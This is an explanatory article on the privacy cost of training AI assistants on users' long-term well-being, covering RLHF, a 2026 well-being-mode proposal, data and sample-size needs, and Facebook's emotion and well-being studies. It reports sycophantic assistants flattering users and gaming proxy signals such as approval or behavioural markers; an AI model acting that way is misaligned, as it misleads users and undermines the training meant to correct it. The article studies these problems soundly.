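# The privacy cost of training AI assistants on users' long-term well-being

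## Why an assistant trained on users' well-being needs records of their lives

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and hold conversations using a large language model, which learns from a large amount of text how to continue a passage plausibly. This first round of training makes the model fluent but doesn't teach it a particular way of helping people, so developers train it further on people's judgements of its replies, usually made within minutes. Some researchers want assistants to learn from whether users are doing better weeks or months later, and one 2026 proposal would let users opt in to a "well-being mode" for this purpose. This kind of training target is a well-being objective, and the information it requires about how users fare later is outcome data.

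Outcome data is of little use for training until someone joins it to the same person's conversations. A mood score of 4 out of 10, for example, is useless unless the developer knows which conversations came before it. Joining the two, known as linkage, causes most of the loss of privacy.

### From a thumbs-up to a reward model

The standard way of training on judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer has the model write two replies to a prompt and asks a person which is better. Thousands of these choices make up a preference dataset of prompts, each with its preferred and rejected reply. The developer uses this dataset to train a second model, the reward model, to score preferred replies above rejected ones. The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to write high-scoring replies.

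Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual formula for the scoring step, the Bradley–Terry model. If two replies have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

$$P = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reply that leads by one point has a chance of about 73%, and one that leads by two points has a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. People only have to say which of two replies is better, not how good each one is.

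Suppose that a woman, Anna, asks an assistant every Sunday evening whether her partner is losing interest in her. The assistant could reassure her that what she describes is normal and that he plainly cares, or it could gently remind her that she asked the same thing last Sunday and suggest that she talk to him. A judge who sees only this exchange may well choose the reassurance, and so may Anna if the app offers her a thumbs-up button. The reward model then learns to score such replies higher, and the assistant learns to write them. But suppose the comfort wears off by Wednesday, and after three months Anna is more anxious than before and still has not spoken to her partner. Nothing in the preference data records this, because her approval was only a proxy, a quick measure used in place of the outcome that matters. The reassurance might instead have been what she needed, but no one could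 tell from the transcript alone.

Immediate judgements have other faults. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions time pressure, ambiguity, and labellers who reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. More careful labellers would help with those, but they still would not know how Anna's next three months went.

Experiments suggest that users can approve of replies that do not benefit them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Some talked to a sycophantic model, which flatters and agrees too readily, and the rest talked to a non-sycophantic one. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. They were also surer that they had been in the right, and about 10% less willing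 to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an enlarged version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. The effect on repair is modest, and the live study measured only intentions right after the chat. Finding out whether anyone's relationship got worse would require asking participants again later.

### Measuring how someone is doing

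Psychologists mostly measure well-being with questions. Life-satisfaction scales measure how people judge their lives as a whole. The best-known one has five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", and people rate their agreement from 1 to 7. Momentary mood questions cover only the present. For example, people might answer "How are you feeling right now?" on a slider from very bad to very good. Other scales measure flourishing, a broad notion of a life going well. One of these, the PERMA Profiler, is named after positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. It has 23 questions answered from 0 to 10, including "To what extent do you feel loved?"

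If Anna answered a mood question at nine on Sunday evening, her answer would probably reflect her relief, which would make it nearly as poor a proxy as the thumbs-up. Her overall life satisfaction may barely move in three months, since it also depends on her job, health and money. The relationship questions in the PERMA Profiler are the most relevant, but they are also the ones she might least like to answer for a software company.

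In *Long-term Measurements*, a survey of how to study chatbots' effects over time, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) discuss replacing the questionnaire with a model that could estimate a person's score from what the person writes. They consider such estimates weak approximations so far, and warn that a user who mentions no distress may still be in distress. The change would probably also do little for privacy, because Anna would skip the form but a program would search all her conversations for signs of her mental state.

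### What one training record contains

For outcome data to train a model, each record needs roughly these fields:

| Field | Why training needs it | Why it is intrusive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable identifier | It connects January's conversations with April's questionnaire | It turns scattered chats into one person's history |
| Conversation | A label such as "relationship advice" does not show which words helped | It holds Anna's fears in her own words, and facts about a partner who never agreed to anything |
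| Model version | Developers change their assistants often, and a result for one version may not hold for the next | Little by itself; combined with dates, it helps single out an account |
| Later report | This is the outcome | It is a direct statement about mood, health or loneliness |
| Time between | Relief after an hour and relief after three months mean different things | Timestamps expose routines, such as who is awake and worried at 2 a.m. |
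| Other life events | A new job or a death in the family may explain a change better than any reply | The developer has to learn things that Anna never brought to the assistant |

Linking a user's records starts before any questionnaire arrives. Mitchell and colleagues compare a user who raises signs of mental health trouble ten times within one conversation, perhaps out of curiosity, with a user who does so once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text is about the same, but the second case is more worrying. Each of Anna's Sundays likewise looks harmless until someone compares it with the others.

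Mitchell and colleagues also point out that people's goals change over months. If Anna decides in the second month that she wants to leave, "feels secure in the relationship" is no longer the right thing to train for. For a similar reason, they prefer dynamic consent, which participants can revisit during the study, to a single form at the start.

A developer can avoid some of the questions about life events by randomly assigning users to versions of the assistant, so that new jobs and bereavements even out between large groups. That works well for comparing two versions, but training is harder because the developer has to decide which replies to credit for a user's well-being. If Anna has three conversations a week with ten replies in each, she receives 360 replies in twelve weeks and then fills in one questionnaire. In RLHF, each judgement applies to a single reply, whereas her one score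 reflects all 360 replies and everything else that happened to her in those weeks. Only records from a great many people could reveal a pattern in such noisy data.

More frequent questionnaires would help, but they would take more of users' time. In one trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants in the AI groups talked to an assigned model every other day for three weeks, with a survey after each session, each week and at the end. These people, who had signed up for a study, each had about ten conversations and more than a dozen surveys to complete.

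### Evaluating, training and personalising

A developer can evaluate an assistant by comparing how users of two versions fare, using a sample of volunteers and an average for each group. In the simplest design, the analyst knows who had which version and what they reported, and never reads a conversation. Training changes how the assistant behaves towards everyone, and it requires conversations from many people, linked to each person's outcomes. Personalising adapts the assistant to one user. For Anna, the result might be just a note that reassurance has not helped her. Personalising requires a long and detailed history of Anna but nobody else's, and in principle that history could stay on her own device.

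In existing products, notes that a user accepted for convenience can also become training material. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* presents memory as a way to personalise replies, but on personal accounts OpenAI may also use remembered information to improve its models if a separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues) defines three principles of privacy law that apply here. Consent means that people knowingly agree to have their data collected and used. Purpose limitation means that a company may use data only for the purpose for which it was collected. Data minimisation means that a company may collect only the data a specific purpose requires, so an evaluator who needs two averages has no good reason to keep transcripts. Minimisation is harder to apply when the objective is well-being, because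 almost any fact about a person's life might bear on whether that life is going well.

European data protection law also distinguishes pseudonymised from anonymous data. Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names, and someone with the key or other suitable information can still work out whom it concerns. Data is anonymous if nobody can do so by any means they are reasonably likely to use. The law applies to pseudonymised data, with stricter rules for health and similar matters, but not to anonymous data. Anna's record cannot be anonymous while it awaits her questionnaire, because someone has to know which conversations her answers belong to. Deleting the key afterwards helps, but her town, her job and her partner's name may still be in the text. King and colleagues cite reporters who identified at least one user from material that contract workers reviewing chats for Meta had shared with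 them.

### What providers already hold

Much of such a record already exists. King and colleagues read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon because its written policies do not mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chat window. Anthropic asked users to opt in until autumn 2025, when it switched to an opt-out. Business customers' chats are typically exempt.

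Google kept chats for 18 months unless the user chose otherwise, and for three years if a human reviewer had seen them. Anthropic kept them for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years if not. As the researchers read the policies, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft said it removed details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. Companies may do less than their privacy policies allow, and the policies change often. Still, five years is long enough to ask a user how things turned out.

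Ordinary requests can also reveal a lot. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) includes King's example of a user who asks for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes. A company could infer from these requests that the user is in poor health and pass that inference on to advertising.

Users can request a copy of their own data, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories that 80 regular users had donated. The files already contain each conversation, its time and the model version used, and the account supplies the identifier. They also contain "memories", short notes that ChatGPT saves about a user for later chats. A search for words like "remember" and "save" suggested that ChatGPT saved 96% of the 2,050 notes without an explicit request from the user. About 52% held something psychological, such as a fear of failure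 in career decisions, and 35% of the users had health information in their notes. The shares for personal and health data are rough, because the AI model GPT-4o labelled the notes and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on average in a sample of 100.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, repeated the exercise with 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and again found that over 95% of memories were automatic. They count personal health information in 21% of 179,057 conversations and 41% of 7,051 memories, but their definition includes details such as age and occupation, which account for 62% of the "health" memories. Symptoms and stigmatised conditions are the main content of about 5% of the conversations and under 4% of the memories. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, likewise found that most of 12,112 memories were mundane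 and a small fraction were sensitive. The mundane memories also matter for a well-being objective, because the record needs life events such as a new job or a house move.

Both audits cover ChatGPT's older list of saved notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system that began to replace it in mid-2026, in which a background process draws on many conversations to keep an up-to-date summary of the user. OpenAI has also begun to collect data from outside the chats. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), an optional feature launched in August, called Computer History, records a user's activity in selected apps and websites on a Mac, but not screenshots or sound. A plugin released a week later can read and search the user's text messages, which in Anna's case would include those from her partner.

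In January, Google also offered to tailor its AI search with data from people's Gmail and Google Photos accounts (Bloomberg, *Google Lets Users Tailor AI Search With Data From Photos, Email*, 2026). Its new Search Services History setting can save images, files and recordings as well as searches, and Google trains AI models on them. The setting is on by default for anyone who had the older activity setting on. Apple is the main exception among the companies in Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*. It handles requests on the device where it can and uses data sent to its servers only to fulfil the request, which also limits how much history it can use to personalise.

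Providers mainly lack the user's later report, and collecting it would undo a protection that some of them now offer. Google promises in *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* to disconnect data from the user's account before training on it. It can do this early because it needs nothing further from the user. A developer training on well-being would have to keep Anna's conversations linked to her until she reported back, weeks or months later.

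## The 2026 proposal for an opt-in well-being mode, and the data it would need

The well-being mode comes from a position paper by three researchers at the University of Toronto and one at Purdue University, published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies offering large language models should provide at least one optional mode, available to any user, that is built for users' long-term well-being. They would keep ordinary RLHF for coding, summarising and searching, where users can usually tell at once whether an answer is good. The new mode would be for advice about relationships, habits, moral questions and hard decisions.

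The 2026 proposal defines well-being as how far a conversation supports a person's life in the longer run, even if it is unpleasant at the time. Its intended outcomes include less regret, steady progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Users could also choose a role for the assistant. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach pushes back. The assistant would briefly explain any pushback, and the user could always overrule it.

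### Why approval within one session falls short

Anderson and colleagues share the worry that immediate judgements favour comforting replies. They add that companies which charge by use or track how many customers return have commercial reasons to favour such replies too. Tests on single conversations also miss harms that build up slowly, such as a belief that hardens over weeks. The paper cites press reports of users who lost sleep and withdrew from their families during long stretches of conversation. A single terrible reply was rarely the cause, and the reports can't show how common such cases are.

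To reward the assistant for how users fare later, a developer has to decide which of the 360 replies Anna received deserve the credit (the credit-assignment problem). Feedback also becomes sparser and noisier as the delay grows, so a developer who sincerely wants to train on well-being may end up training on ratings and time spent again, because it has much more of that data.

### Three training signals and their cost

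In one of the paper's examples, which resembles Anna's case, a user keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals and the assistant keeps replying that the other person is probably just busy. Anderson and colleagues propose three signals for penalising this pattern and rank them by cost.

Behavioural markers require the least data from users. They are features of a single reply that psychologists connect with well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty, inviting her to consider another person's view, or supporting her without endorsing her interpretation. A person or a model can score them from the text, so the developer could train on them much as it does in RLHF and never ask Anna how she is in April. But someone has to check that high-scoring replies lead to better outcomes, and Anderson and colleagues say this has not yet been done. Until then, a marker is another proxy,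 chosen by psychologists instead of users. A single study of volunteers might validate it, but the developer should repeat the check after training, because an assistant can learn to produce the marker without the benefit.

A value model costs more. It predicts, partway through a user's history, how things will turn out. Suppose it expects Anna to score 5.0 out of 10 in three months, and raises this to 5.2 after a particular reply. The developer can reward the reply immediately for the increase of 0.2. One way to do this, potential-based shaping, adds a bonus at each step equal to the change in the prediction. If $\Phi(s_t)$ is the prediction at step $t$, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the bonus is

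$$F_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

When the bonuses are added up over a whole history, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the last prediction minus the first. The developer sets the last prediction to zero once the real outcome is in. The total bonus then depends only on Anna's situation at the start, which the assistant can't influence, so the bonuses speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. This is guaranteed only while Anna's real answer is part of the reward. A developer who trains on the predictions alone doesn't need the questionnaires, but the assistant then learns to raise the predicted score even where the prediction is wrong.

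The signal that needs the most data about users is a direct comparison of whole conversation histories. The developer ranks a history that ends in clarity or low regret above one that ends in "I wish I'd seen it sooner". This mostly avoids the need to assign credit to individual replies. However, if Anna's history ends better than another user's, that may be because her partner was kinder. A fair comparison needs two users in similar situations, and the developer has to know a good deal about both to match them.

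Anderson and colleagues don't list the records behind each signal, but they follow from how the signals work:

| Signal | Personal data to build it | Personal data to validate it | Personal data to run it in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural markers | Few or none; researchers can write example exchanges | Volunteers' conversations linked to their later reports | Single exchanges |
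| Value model | Many users' dated histories, each linked to an outcome | Linked histories from people outside the training data | New histories, plus their outcomes if the shaping guarantee is to hold |
| Trajectory comparison | Pairs of full histories with outcomes and background facts | Later reports from people outside the training data | New histories with outcomes as the assistant changes |

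The abstract of *Position* on the conference website calls for "incorporating longitudinal metrics into training", but the full paper proposes using opt-in follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only where researchers have validated them. This order matters for privacy because evaluation doesn't need most of the data listed in the table.

### Monitoring each user for signs of trouble

In addition to the training, Anderson and colleagues want the mode to watch for repeated reassurance-seeking, growing certainty based on weak evidence, increasing distress, disrupted sleep or work, and dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions. The assistant could then slow the conversation down, name the pattern or offer a different mode, and suggest outside help if things got worse.

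This may be the part that would help Anna most, but it requires observing her continuously. To notice that she is sleeping badly, software has to compare the times she writes over several weeks. To notice dependence, it has to track which decisions she brings to the assistant. Anna can ignore a questionnaire when it arrives, but the monitoring continues for as long as she uses the mode. It also produces new information about her health, because a flag for "increasing distress" is a judgement about her mental state, whether or not it is correct.

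Mitchell and colleagues argue that monitoring for mental health risks must use privacy-preserving techniques, such as local differential privacy. With this technique, a user's device adds random noise to data before sending it. The noise averages out over many people, so a company could estimate how many users are in distress. But the noise would also make any one person's data unreliable, and the assistant needs reliable data about Anna in particular. Some system therefore has to work with her exact history, though it could run on her own device, because monitoring one person doesn't require anyone else's records.

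### How many answers an evaluation needs

Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to two versions of an assistant and asks them three months later how they are. The number of answers it needs depends mainly on the size of the difference it wants to detect. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of people in each group:

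$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The two $z$ values reflect the risks the developer accepts. By convention it accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists ($\alpha$) and a 20% chance of missing a real one ($\beta$), which statisticians call 80% power. *Statistical primer* lists the corresponding values as 1.960 and 0.842. For a difference of 0.05 standard deviations,

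$$n = \frac{2\,(1.960 + 0.842)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 6{,}280$$

answers per version. If scores on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2 points, the developer is looking for a difference of a tenth of a point. That is tiny for any one person, but a realistic size to plan for. Naqvi and colleagues report that two active teaching methods often differ by only 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, and two releases of the same assistant are probably more alike than two ways of teaching. An assistant is also a small part of most people's lives.

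Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the required sample, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a difference of 0.2 requires about 393 people per version, while 0.025 requires about 25,100. Naqvi and colleagues also warn against confusing completed responses with invitations. If one person in five replies, getting 6,280 responses per version requires about 31,400 invitations per version, or 62,800 in all.

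Collecting this many answers is easy for a company with millions of users, and it needn't be very intrusive, because each answer has to include only a score and the version the person used. Asking people at the start as well would reduce the number of participants needed. If people's first and second scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first cuts that number roughly in half, to about 3,200 per version. But the developer would then have to link each person's answers across three months, so it would learn more about each participant.

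Sending more survey invitations won't correct bias in who replies. If one version drives its unhappiest users away and they ignore the survey, that version will look better than it is. The developer should therefore compare response rates between versions as well as scores.

### Why credit for individual replies takes far more

The developer may also want to know which replies made the better version better. If the advantage of 0.05 standard deviations came equally from all 360 replies that Anna receives, each would contribute about 0.00014 standard deviations. Detecting the effect of changing one reply would take $360^2$ times as many answers as detecting the whole advantage, or about 814 million per version.

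A developer would instead group similar replies and test whether one kind, such as reassurance, helps. If reassurance made up 36 of the 360 replies and contributed a tenth of the advantage, an experiment that changed only reassurance would need a hundred times the original sample, or about 628,000 answers per version. If reassurance explained the whole advantage, 6,280 would be enough, but the developer would not know that in advance and would have to test other kinds of reply too. The developer would also need a person or a program to read the conversations and identify the reassurance.

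Learning from one score at the end is still possible in principle. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) treat the final score as the sum of unseen rewards for each step. They estimate those rewards by least squares, which finds the values that best fit the observed totals. Anna's record might contain 36 reassurances, 10 challenges and 50 practical suggestions, with one well-being score for all of them. With enough records from other users, each with a different mixture and score, a developer could estimate what each kind of reply contributes.

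Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, go further and show that a learner can learn from a single good-or-bad label at the end of each episode. They assume the labels come from a statistical model of a particular form, and call the setting "an extreme test case for theory". In practice, *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that common training methods may need many samples, because the final reward gives every step the same or similar feedback.

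Asking her every fortnight would be a compromise. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) study this kind of arrangement in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, where feedback arrives at the end of each segment of a longer episode. They say it is unclear whether scoring only the whole episode is inefficient when episodes are long, so there is no settled figure for how much a developer would lose by asking less often. Their theoretical results also address an easier problem than well-being training, since they assume that the score reflects what happened within the episode, whereas Anna's also reflects the rest of her life.

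### A wider programme with the same appetite for data

In May 2026, *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposed a broader version of the same aim, arguing that AI developers should actively support human flourishing as well as prevent harm. Researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the paper in a personal capacity. It criticises existing tests of flourishing for relying mostly on single questions and answers, and calls for studies that follow people over time and collect both self-reports and observed data on mood, loneliness and emotional satisfaction.

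They also want to know whether users gain autonomy, skills and resilience, or come to depend on the assistant. For Anna, it would matter whether she learns to spend a Sunday evening in doubt without opening the app. A mood score alone wouldn't show this, since she might feel fine because the app is always there.

Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale data of this kind is hard to collect, so they suggest short-term measures that might predict later flourishing, such as whether a user finishes a task while also learning to do it alone. These measures could spare most users the long follow-up, but like Anderson's behavioural markers, they first need validation against real outcomes. Laukkonen and colleagues also favour assistants with memories that track a user's goals, values and growth over long periods, which would mean keeping a detailed history of each person.

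Laukkonen and colleagues argue that flourishing varies with culture, circumstances and stage of life, and that communities should be able to adapt assistants to their own values. This makes the data problem harder, because a separate comparison for each community needs a separate sample, and people in a small community are easier to recognise. Twenty communities that each wanted to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would need about 251,000 answers in total. Laukkonen and colleagues treat privacy mainly as something an AI system might violate, and don't discuss how to protect the long-term records their own programme would create.

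### The privacy objection and the reply to it

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge the objection that long-term measurement is too noisy and too sensitive for a training target, and that attempting it at scale could encourage intrusive data collection or surveillance. They agree that measurement is difficult and must protect privacy by design, but reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives and are not audited. They ask for outcome signals that are opt-in, minimal and privacy-preserving, with evaluation rules that expose the trade-offs.

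This is a persuasive argument about what to aim for. If a company is going to influence Anna's habits anyway, it might as well pursue something she would choose for herself and publish the results. The argument is much weaker on privacy, because an unaudited engagement metric can reveal less than an audited measure of loneliness. A company can count her visits without asking whether she feels loved. "Minimal" is also vague, since it could mean a version number and a score, or a year of conversations if the developer is building a value model. The governance proposals would require companies to disclose what each mode optimises for and how they evaluate it, but would not limit how long they keep the records or who can read them.

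A defender could add that the main loss of privacy has already happened, since providers hold long histories of their users, and that one more number every three months seems a small addition. When 300 people used their European right of access to obtain their ChatGPT data for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the files included names, phone numbers and email addresses as well as the chats.

That is largely right for evaluation but not for training, because linking people's chats to their questionnaires adds information that neither contains alone. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), for example, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, about their well-being and social lives, and collected 464,687 chat messages from 237 of them. Conversations in which people disclosed a lot about themselves often concerned emotional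 distress (60.8%), suicidal thoughts (18.0%) or substance use (17.5%). A dark story in the chats may be only role-play, but survey answers, such as whether a participant was lonely, help a reader judge which stories came from people who really were doing badly.

A model can learn to make the same judgement about people who never volunteered. In this study, people who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, although a single survey can't establish which caused the other. A developer with enough linked records could train a value model on such patterns and run it on every user's stored chats. Anna could decline the well-being mode and still receive an estimated well-being score, based on what other people agreed to share. Making the mode opt-in doesn't prevent this unless the company also promises to apply the model only to people who joined.

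To protect privacy, Zhang and colleagues let participants review their chats and remove sensitive passages on their own computers before uploading anything. The researchers summarised the chats with a model on their own server. A company could copy both measures, but a user who removes the most painful passages also removes much of what a value model would need to learn from.

### Who would opt in

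Only 21% of the participants shared their chats, even with a $20 bonus on top of the $4 for the survey. Other things being equal, people were more likely to share if they had lower well-being, were single, had used the app for longer or were more willing to disclose personal matters to chatbots. People who used the app intensively were less likely to share. (The paper's text reverses this last result, but its regression table is clear.) Participants also had to install a browser extension and could choose which conversations to submit, so the sample probably over-represents people who are comfortable with computers, and chats that participants minded sharing least.

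If a well-being mode attracted mostly unhappy, talkative people who use the assistant in moderation, a randomised evaluation would still compare versions fairly for those who joined, but the results might not hold for anyone else. The bias is more serious for training, because heavy users, who may be at most risk of dependence, would supply too few examples. Mitchell and colleagues warn that participants who know researchers are logging their chats may talk differently from ordinary users, and a well-being mode would log chats indefinitely.

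Requiring users to opt in also reduces the amount of data available. If one user in five agrees to share conversations and one in five of those later answers the questionnaire, only one in 25 provides a complete record. The experiment on reassurance needs 628,000 answers per version, so the company would have to approach 15.7 million users for each version.

Statisticians can partly correct for the bias. Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person was to share their chats and adjusts the results for it. They could do this because the people who kept their chats private had still answered the survey, including questions about age, gender and relationship status. A company would need similar facts about the users who declined the well-being mode, and would have to get them by asking those users or looking at their accounts.

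## Facebook's experiments on its users' emotions and well-being

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, is probably the closest precedent for an AI company that wants outcome data about its own users. In January 2012, it altered what 689,003 people saw on its site to find out whether their own posts would become happier or sadder. It did not ask them first, which avoided the bias that arises when only some users opt in. In later years it surveyed users about their well-being, joined some of their answers to records of what they did on the site, and began a study of people who stopped using it.

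### The News Feed experiment

Friends on Facebook post more than anyone can read, so software decides which posts appear in each user's News Feed. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) used this filter to test whether emotions spread between people without face-to-face contact. Kramer worked at Facebook and the other two at Cornell University.

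For one week, the filter hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users, and some posts containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number, though users could still find it on the friend's own page. Positive words appeared in 47% of posts and negative words in 22%, so hiding positive posts removed more of a feed. Each group therefore had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

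Software counted the positive and negative words in people's own status updates, more than three million posts in all, and no researcher read them. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their updates fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect, at about the same size. Participants wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so the largest of these effects amounts to one fewer positive word every five weeks.

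That effect was 0.02 standard deviations. (The paper gives its smallest effect as 0.001, but the accompanying test statistic implies about 0.01, so 0.001 is probably a misprint.) Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 39,000 people per group, by the formula used earlier for comparing two versions of an assistant. Facebook had about 155,000 people in each of four groups and sent no questionnaires.

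The experiment also did not measure how anyone felt. A word count scores "happy" and "not happy" the same, and people whose friends seem gloomy may keep good news to themselves without becoming gloomy. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can slightly change how people write, but weaker evidence that it changes their mood.

The experiment had a clearer effect on how much people wrote. Hiding positive posts cut the number of words they wrote by 3.3%, while hiding negative ones cut it by 0.3%. Kramer and his co-authors describe the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, so Facebook learned from the same data about users' moods and what keeps them posting.

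### What the users had agreed to

The users in the experiment had not volunteered and could not decline to take part. Kramer and his co-authors wrote that the experiment was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which everyone accepts when opening an account, and that accepting it constituted informed consent. Kashmir Hill reported in Forbes in 2014 that Facebook had added "research" to the policy's list of uses for personal data only in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Facebook replied that it had always asked permission to use people's information to provide and improve its services.

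Cornell's ethics board decided that the project was outside its authority because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The journal, PNAS, requires its authors to follow the Common Rule, the American federal policy on research with human subjects, under which people should normally give informed consent and be able to opt out. But the rule did not bind Facebook, as a private company. A month after the paper appeared in print, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, by the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, defended the decision to publish but said that Facebook's data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with the principles of informed consent and allowing people to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

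The claim of informed consent is hard to accept, because even a user who had read the whole policy would not have known that Facebook might hide friends' cheerful posts to study the effect. A clause like this would also fall well short of the explicit consent that European law can require for health data.

The experiment exposed fairly little personal data to people, because a program counted the words and the researchers published averages. Most of the anger was about the manipulation. A developer that evaluates an assistant using only a version number and a mood score would protect Anna's privacy quite well, but could still wrong her by experimenting on her without asking.

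### The 2017 document on teenagers' insecurities

In May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that two Facebook executives in Australia had prepared for a bank, a potential advertiser. According to the newspaper, the executives wrote that Facebook could tell from posts, photos and other activity when teenagers felt stressed, anxious, useless or like a failure, and mentioned moments when young people need a confidence boost. The document covered 6.4 million school pupils, students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand.

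Facebook called the article misleading. It said it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It also admitted that the research had bypassed its normal review process.

Aggregating data makes it harder to identify people, but it doesn't stop anyone from exploiting a pattern that many of them share. The executives reportedly said that young people build up confidence from Monday to Thursday and show off achievements at the weekend. An advertiser who knows this can buy advertisements for a Tuesday without learning anything about a particular teenager.

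Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, told the US Senate in 2025 that the company had let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt low, for example by showing beauty advertisements to girls who had just deleted a selfie. Meta said her testimony was full of false claims.

Other internal research shows how a company can use a survey to find signs of distress in people who never answered it. School districts suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap describe several such studies in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that quotes documents Meta had to hand over. In 2017, an intern and his colleagues surveyed 1,300 Facebook users, built a model from the answers and concluded that "nearly 200k people" could be called addicted. A year later, researchers matched 20,000 American users' survey answers with their demographic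 details and a month of their activity to measure "problematic use". Meta defined this as frequent guilt or lack of control combined with harm to sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. The researchers classed 3.1% of these users as severe cases and 55% as mild ones.

Meta's researchers associated problematic use with frequent checking, long hours and passive scrolling late at night. The company already logs these habits for all its users. It could use them to find people who need a break or people who are unlikely to resist one more notification. An assistant that learns to recognise Anna's worst Sundays would raise the same problem, because a flag marking her as anxious and awake could be used to suggest that she call a friend or to offer her a premium subscription.

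The districts mainly accuse Meta of hiding these studies and doing too little about their findings, and some evidence suggests that revenue influenced its response. In 2020 Meta tested hiding like counts on posts, after research linked getting few likes to worse mental health in some teenagers. According to Platformer, state attorneys general presented evidence that Meta expected hiding the counts to reduce advertising revenue by 1% and then declined to make it the default. Meta has long maintained that the results were inconclusive.

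### The study of people who stopped using Facebook

In late 2019, Meta's researchers designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, to measure the effect of the company's apps more directly. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with a group who carried on as normal. Working with the research firm Nielsen, they would combine surveys with logs from both apps and usage data from participants' phones. Besides well-being, they wanted to study political polarisation, news consumption and everyday social contact. The study needed far more data per person than the News Feed experiment, but unlike in that experiment, participants had to know they were taking part.

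People in the pilot tests who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal results quoted in the districts' brief. Meta then halted the project. The districts say it did so because it disliked the findings, which they say it blamed internally on participants' exposure to negative media coverage of the company. Some staff disagreed. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether media conditioning could explain the whole effect, and a researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

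According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta's spokesman Andy Stone answered that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. He also said that the lawsuit relied on "cherry-picked quotes". In a longer defense on social media, Stone implied that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", Fast Company reported. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, and any who had read that it was bad for them may have expected to feel better and answered accordingly.

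This objection is reasonable, but it was just as true when Meta's researchers designed the study, and they described their design as "of much higher quality" than outside work. It is a better reason to discount the result or add controls than to end the research. The pilot can't settle the matter, because the underlying documents were not public when the districts filed their brief, and the passages quoted in the brief don't give the size of the effect.

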